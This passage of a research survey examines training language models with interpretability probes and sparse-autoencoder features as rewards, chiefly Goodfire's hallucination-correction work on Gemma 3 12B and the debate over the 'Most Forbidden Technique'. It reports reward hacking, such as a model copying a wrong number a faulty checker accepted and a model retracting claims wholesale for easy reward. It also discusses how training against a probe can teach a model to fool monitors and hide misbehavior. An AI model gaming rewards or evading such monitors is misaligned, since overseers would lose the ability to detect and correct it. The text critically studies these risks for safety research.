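Yeung and Ramaswamy's three safer designs all take their reward from a verifier, as does Parekh and Goyal's filter. Yet Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the designs matter most for tasks without a verifier, such as open-ended writing, where a probe might be the only signal available. For those tasks, the course project supports only the read-only uses. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewards computed without correct answers tend to produce reward hacking or a loss of variety.

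Where a verifier does exist, a probe may add little. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a forum post, describes training a model of the same size with a faulty checker that also accepted a wrong number printed in the prompt. The model soon copied that number every time. A probe detected the copies with an AUROC of 0.998, but simply comparing the answer with the prompt caught all of them.

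### Sparse features as feedback

Yeung and Ramaswamy wondered whether a different signal would make a better reward. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. Only a few of the many features are active at a time, and the hope is that each one stands for one recognizable thing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses such features to detect when a robot is failing.

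*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (ICML 2026) uses features of the robot model Octo-Base to choose actions. In a small pilot, these features were associated with success. The program then sampled several short action sequences and executed the one with the highest feature score, without any training. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four simulated episodes, the same as when sequences were chosen at random. The same sampling procedure without choosing among sequences succeeded in three episodes, and the unmodified model succeeded in all four.

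Four episodes are too few to show that the features did harm, but they do show that a program can optimize a feature score without visible benefit, even when it only selects among samples. In Countdown, selection worked because the probe ranked the model's own answers very accurately. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that choosing the best of many samples can fail when the score poorly approximates the real goal.

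Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most features in their robot models corresponded to memorized training sequences, which suggests one reason why robot features may be poor guides.

A forum report, *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, is more positive. It has had less scrutiny than the other work here because LessWrong's automated screening rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. The report describes training Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reward combined a check of the final answer with a small bonus, which rose with ten features that were more active in correct solutions and fell with ten that were more active in wrong ones.

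The author's model card, *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, gives the results of three short runs on 100 test questions, starting from an accuracy of 64 percent:

| Reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 74% |
| Answer check and sparse features | 76% |
| Answer check and a single raw direction | 65% |

The two-question gain from rewarding the features is well within chance. The 11-point gap between the features and the raw direction is more interesting, because both signals predicted correctness about equally well before training (correlations of 0.54 and 0.51). The author concludes that the autoencoder makes a readable signal usable as a reward. But the direction came from layer 13 and the features from layer 18, and each reward had only one run, so the gap may have other causes.

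In a longer run with the feature bonus, accuracy on 500 questions rose from 64 to 83 percent. The author did not report a matching run with the answer check alone, which had produced most of the improvement in the short runs. Much of the 19-point gain may come from the model learning to handle the plain prompt format used in training. With its usual chat format, the untrained model already answered 88 to 89 percent of smaller samples of GSM8K questions correctly.

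## Hallucination probes used as rewards in Gemma 3 12B

Probe scores also served as rewards in a much larger experiment, with a better outcome than the correctness reward in Countdown. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) work at Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools. In *Features as Rewards*, they trained Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements, and used probes to grade the corrections. The trained model left 58 percent fewer hallucinations in its answers than the original model when probes ran alongside it, and 10 percent fewer without the probes.

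### Four probes and a grader with web search

A short program can check an answer in Countdown, but checking a biography takes a search for every name and date. Prasad and colleagues paid for such searches once, to label training data for the probes. They used LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The labeling went as follows:

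1. The original Gemma answered each question four times.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted every checkable claim. There were about 65 per answer and nearly 5 million in total.
3. Gemini searched the web and marked each claim as supported, not supported or undecided. It did this twice, and a verdict counted only if both runs agreed. About 23 percent of the claims were not supported.
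4. For each unsupported claim, the original Gemma chose to keep, retract or correct it, and wrote a response.
5. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search.

Only 14.7 percent of Gemma's corrections fixed the error. Its retractions withdrew the claim they were supposed to 69.4 percent of the time, but retracting is easier because it doesn't require giving the correct answer. Prasad and colleagues then trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's labels. The table gives the probes' AUROC on questions not used to train them.

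| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixed the error | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdrew the right claim | 0.88 |

When the finished system writes an answer, the first probe marks the claims and the second estimates how likely each is to be false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. It can insert the response right after the claim, and the model continues from there. In one answer, the model wrote that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion. The inserted text began "actually, let me check that" and gave the correct number, seven.

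Using probes made the rewards much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps at $3,818. Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for all 360 steps. These comparisons exclude the cost of labeling the probes' training data, which took roughly 1.65 million requests and would have cost about $58,000 at the same fee per search. Including that cost reduces the saving on a first run from about 90-fold to about sixfold, although developers can reuse the probes.

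### Rewards for corrections and retractions

During training, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and reinforcement learning made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depended on a probe and on several checks by the original Gemma, which received written instructions for judging each response.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
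| Too vague, or mentions the fact-checking setup | 0 |
| Does something other than the action it announced | 0 |
| Any other correction | Correction probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Correction that fails a stricter test of detail | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Any other retraction | Retraction probe's score minus λ, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, times 0.65 |

The number λ keeps the model from retracting everything. It starts at 0, and after each step the program updates it:

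$$\lambda_{n+1}=\lambda_n+0.2\,(\hat r-0.4)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the share of retractions among the usable responses, so λ rises whenever that share is above 40 percent. If the share is 90 percent, λ goes from 0 to 0.1. A retraction with a probe score of 0.9 then gets a reward of 0.52, while a correction with the same score gets 0.9.

Gemini's grades on test questions suggest this mattered. The table shows the percentage of correctly flagged hallucinations that the model fixed or properly retracted, averaged over three random seeds.

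| Training step | Fixed | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| 96 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 30.8 |
| 360 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 52.2 |

By step 60, the model had found the easier way to earn rewards and was fixing fewer errors than before. The total had already reached its final level, so it did not reflect the later improvement. By step 360, the model fixed almost four times as many errors as the original model. Gemini did not score any responses during reinforcement learning, so this is good evidence that the rewards improved the model's behavior.

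Training also made the model more likely to change true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, of which there are about 1.3 per answer. The original model left 37 percent of these claims unchanged, but the trained model left only 0.1 percent unchanged. Prasad and colleagues' reward rules list no reward for keeping a claim, so training did not reward the model for recognizing when a flag was wrong. In about 3 percent of answers with inserted text, a mistaken response disrupted the rest of the answer. Asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then went on discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

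### With and without the probes

The 58 percent figure combines the effects of training, inserted text and corrections. The table separates these effects, using averages over three seeds. The third column subtracts hallucinations that the model fixed or retracted and adds true claims that it wrongly changed.

| Setup | Hallucinations written per answer | Left at the end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
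| Original model alone | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Original model, probes, responses inserted | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, probes, responses not inserted | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, probes, responses inserted | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing among 32 responses | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

A user who downloaded only the trained model would still get almost 16 hallucinations in an answer of about 63 claims. This is a 10 percent improvement, even though the rewards applied only to corrections and retractions, not to the answers themselves. Learning to correct false claims seems to have made the model slightly less likely to write them. The average number of claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 before training to 63.4 after, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

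Inserting responses into the answer accounts for the largest part of the reduction. Even the original model, whose responses were mostly unsuccessful, wrote 26 percent fewer hallucinations when they were inserted. Goodfire suggests that an early correction keeps the model from building further claims on an error, and may also make it more careful in general. Answers with inserted responses contain somewhat fewer claims, about 59 with the trained model, but this explains only a small part of the drop because the share of false claims also fell, from 28 to 16 percent.

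A retracted hallucination counts as removed, even though the user still sees it before the retraction. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a Siemens-Alstom merger in 2005. It then added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the user should check the source. Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction because the Commission blocked the merger in 2019, but the answer doesn't tell the user the right year or confirm that the merger was blocked.

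Prasad and colleagues found few side effects on other tasks. The MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers from the two models and chose the trained model's answer in 50.9 percent of pairs.

### Reading the reward from a frozen copy

Like the probe in Parekh and Goyal's filter, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the model in training. Training can therefore change how probable a response is, but not its probe score. For example, a false correction that scores 0.3 at the start would still score 0.3 at step 300, however much the trained model's activations had drifted. If the probes read the trained model instead, the drift alone could raise the score to 0.8, and training would then reward the false correction.

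The frozen copy protects against drift. With it, moving information around inside the trained model, as the classifiers with penalized attention did, doesn't raise the reward unless the text changes. Goodfire explains the benefit differently, writing that the frozen copy keeps the gradient from flowing through the probes. But, as in Countdown, no gradient would flow through the probes even if they read the trained model.

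The frozen copy can't protect against misleading text, because a false correction written in a style the probe associates with good corrections would score highly on any copy. Prasad and colleagues rely on three other safeguards against such text.

The probes are deliberately simple, because a complex reward model has more ways to fit its training labels and still give wrong scores on new text. The correction and retraction probes each consist of a single attention layer with an output layer on top. Simplicity alone does not guarantee that training against a probe will work, since the Countdown probe was even simpler and training against it failed.

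The original Gemma's checks rule out unreadable, vague or off-topic responses, but they do not test whether a correction is true. A false correction that is fluent and specific passes them all, so only the probe's score can make the model less likely to produce one.

The third safeguard discourages strange text by penalizing the model when its word probabilities move far from those of a reference copy. The program replaced the reference copy with the current model every 192 steps, so the model could move further from its starting point over the whole run.

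Prasad and colleagues conclude that their precautions worked because learning the desired behavior was easier for the model than misleading the probes. They add that this could change with more training. They did not repeat the training without the frozen copy or any of the checks, so their results don't show which precautions, if any, were necessary.

The results show that the choice of signal matters. In one comparison, the original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim. Choosing among them by probe score fixed or retracted 34 percent of the hallucinations, compared with 22 percent when choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more.

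### Testing the probes after training

Prasad and colleagues ran the localization and classification probes on the trained model's activations and compared the flagged claims with Gemini's verdicts. The probes caught 61 percent of the hallucinations, compared with 62 percent on the original model, so the training had hardly affected them. Of the claims they flagged, 88 percent were false. When responses were inserted into the answers, the share of hallucinations caught fell from 62 percent on the original model to 56 percent on the trained one. This drop could mean that the probes had become worse, or that the trained model now avoided the hallucinations that are easiest to detect.

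These results can't show whether a probe still works after being used as a reward, because training never rewarded the model for changing these two probes' scores. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, blurs this point by describing the use of a probe as a reward and then saying that, surprisingly, "the probe can still detect hallucinations" in the trained model. The probe that detects hallucinations is not one of the two that supplied the rewards.

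In the test of the reward probes, the trained model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. The program then picked the response with the highest probe score among those that took the most common action, such as correcting the claim. It did this once using the trained model's activations and once using the frozen copy's, and Gemini graded the chosen responses.

| Activations the probes read | Fixed | Retracted |
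|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| Frozen copy | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The paper's text describes this as a test with one seed, but its appendix lists three, and the table gives their averages. The two sources of activations are practically interchangeable, so a developer can run the probes on the trained model without keeping the frozen original in memory. Their similarity also suggests that the activations drifted little in ways that affect the probes, so using the frozen original may have made little difference in this run.

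The test would miss any weakness the two readings share. The same probes score the same responses in both cases, so a misleading style would raise both scores alike. The grades would reveal this only if the style made the chosen responses clearly worse.

The test also doesn't measure how well the scores separate good responses from bad ones. Choosing among 32 responses raised the share of fixed or retracted hallucinations from 17.1 to 30.7 percent before training, but only from 52.2 to 55.3 percent after training. The probes may now separate the responses less well, or the responses may have become more alike. The vote on the action also affects both results. A new AUROC for the reward probes, computed on newly labeled responses from the trained model, would help settle this, but Prasad and colleagues don't report one.

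Gemini's grades are not a fully independent check on the final results, because Gemini also labeled the data for the probes, with the same instructions and search tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes learn to accept it, training makes it more common, and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 examples by hand during the project but give no error rate.

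Heatmaps of the attention weights inside the reward probes show that, in successful corrections, the weight fell mostly on names and on words that relate them. In a failed correction, more of it fell on punctuation. The heatmaps don't show which words determined the score, because activations mix information from many words.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many people in AI safety object to this kind of training in principle. In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, named it "the Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is that developers may train a model on its final output, but never on how it arrived at that output or on what an interpretability technique reveals about it. He argues, as quoted in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, that people need interpretability techniques to detect misbehavior, and that training on what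 these techniques reveal teaches the model to defeat them, so people can no longer see the model's thinking where they most need to.

Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), quotes a version of the idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, before the rule existed. Yudkowsky wrote that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Models rewarded for satisfying a monitor have sometimes learned to satisfy it without behaving better.

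McGrath's essay drew this objection to Goodfire because it proposes using interpretability throughout training to control what a model learns from each example. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), Satya Benson asked whether this was a case of the forbidden technique. One person replied that training pressure would move into the parts of the model that nobody understands. A commenter on *themanxloiner's shortform* worried that a company now existed to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, which would make interpretability harder for everyone.

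McGrath of Goodfire accepts that if developers simply send gradients through a probe to remove a behavior, the model learns to fool the probe. He cites the hallucination work as evidence that fairly simple changes, such as the frozen copy, can prevent this. He also proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while the testing tools can be slow and thorough because developers run them only once, before release. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. In the discussion with themanxloiner, he wrote that he would endorse the technique for training a frontier model only with a strong solution to this problem.

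Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation. *Our Series B*, its funding announcement, describes better control over training as part of the platform the company is building. *Large Language Models*, a page for customers, advertises the 58 percent reduction. McGrath thinks the leading AI companies are unlikely customers, partly because they could develop the methods themselves, but he named reducing hallucinations as an example of something that might make sense to sell.

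Researchers outside the company have also defended this line of work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of behavior but forbid measures of internals. He writes that developers can use an internal signal the model could fool, as long as the model has an easier way to do well. This fits the hallucination case, where a model that doesn't know the right answer can always earn a reward by retracting the claim. In Countdown, the model had no such option and had to find a correct equation.

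Nanda worries more about training that keeps refitting the probe than about training against a fixed one, because refitting may leave the model with activations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably fit a new one afterwards. He lists this as an open question, along with how much harder a probe is to break when no gradients pass through it.

A critic in the comments on Nanda's post answered that developers need a detector they have not trained against. Developers who train on behavior can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations, but if they train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, it may only be hidden. The critic also expects AI companies to use any helpful method until someone proves that it does harm. Nanda replied that interpretability includes more than one technique, so when one kind of probe breaks, other kinds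 may still work, and so may probes for other concepts.

Nanda's reply and McGrath's proposal both allow training on some internal signals if developers hold others back for testing. The held-back measure's mistakes have to be unrelated to the training signal's. Suppose a reward probe wrongly approves 10 percent of false corrections, and training makes those corrections common. A second probe with the same error rate will catch about 90 percent of them if its mistakes are unrelated to the first probe's, but none if both probes learned the same mistakes from the same labels.

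By this standard, the Gemma experiment held back little. The localization and classification probes were not used in the reward, but they were also trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini graded the results. A better test would be to have people check a sample of the final answers against sources they find themselves. For traits that nobody can look up, such as whether a model is lying, developers may have only other internal measures to hold back. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so training that undermines this assumption could break them all at once.
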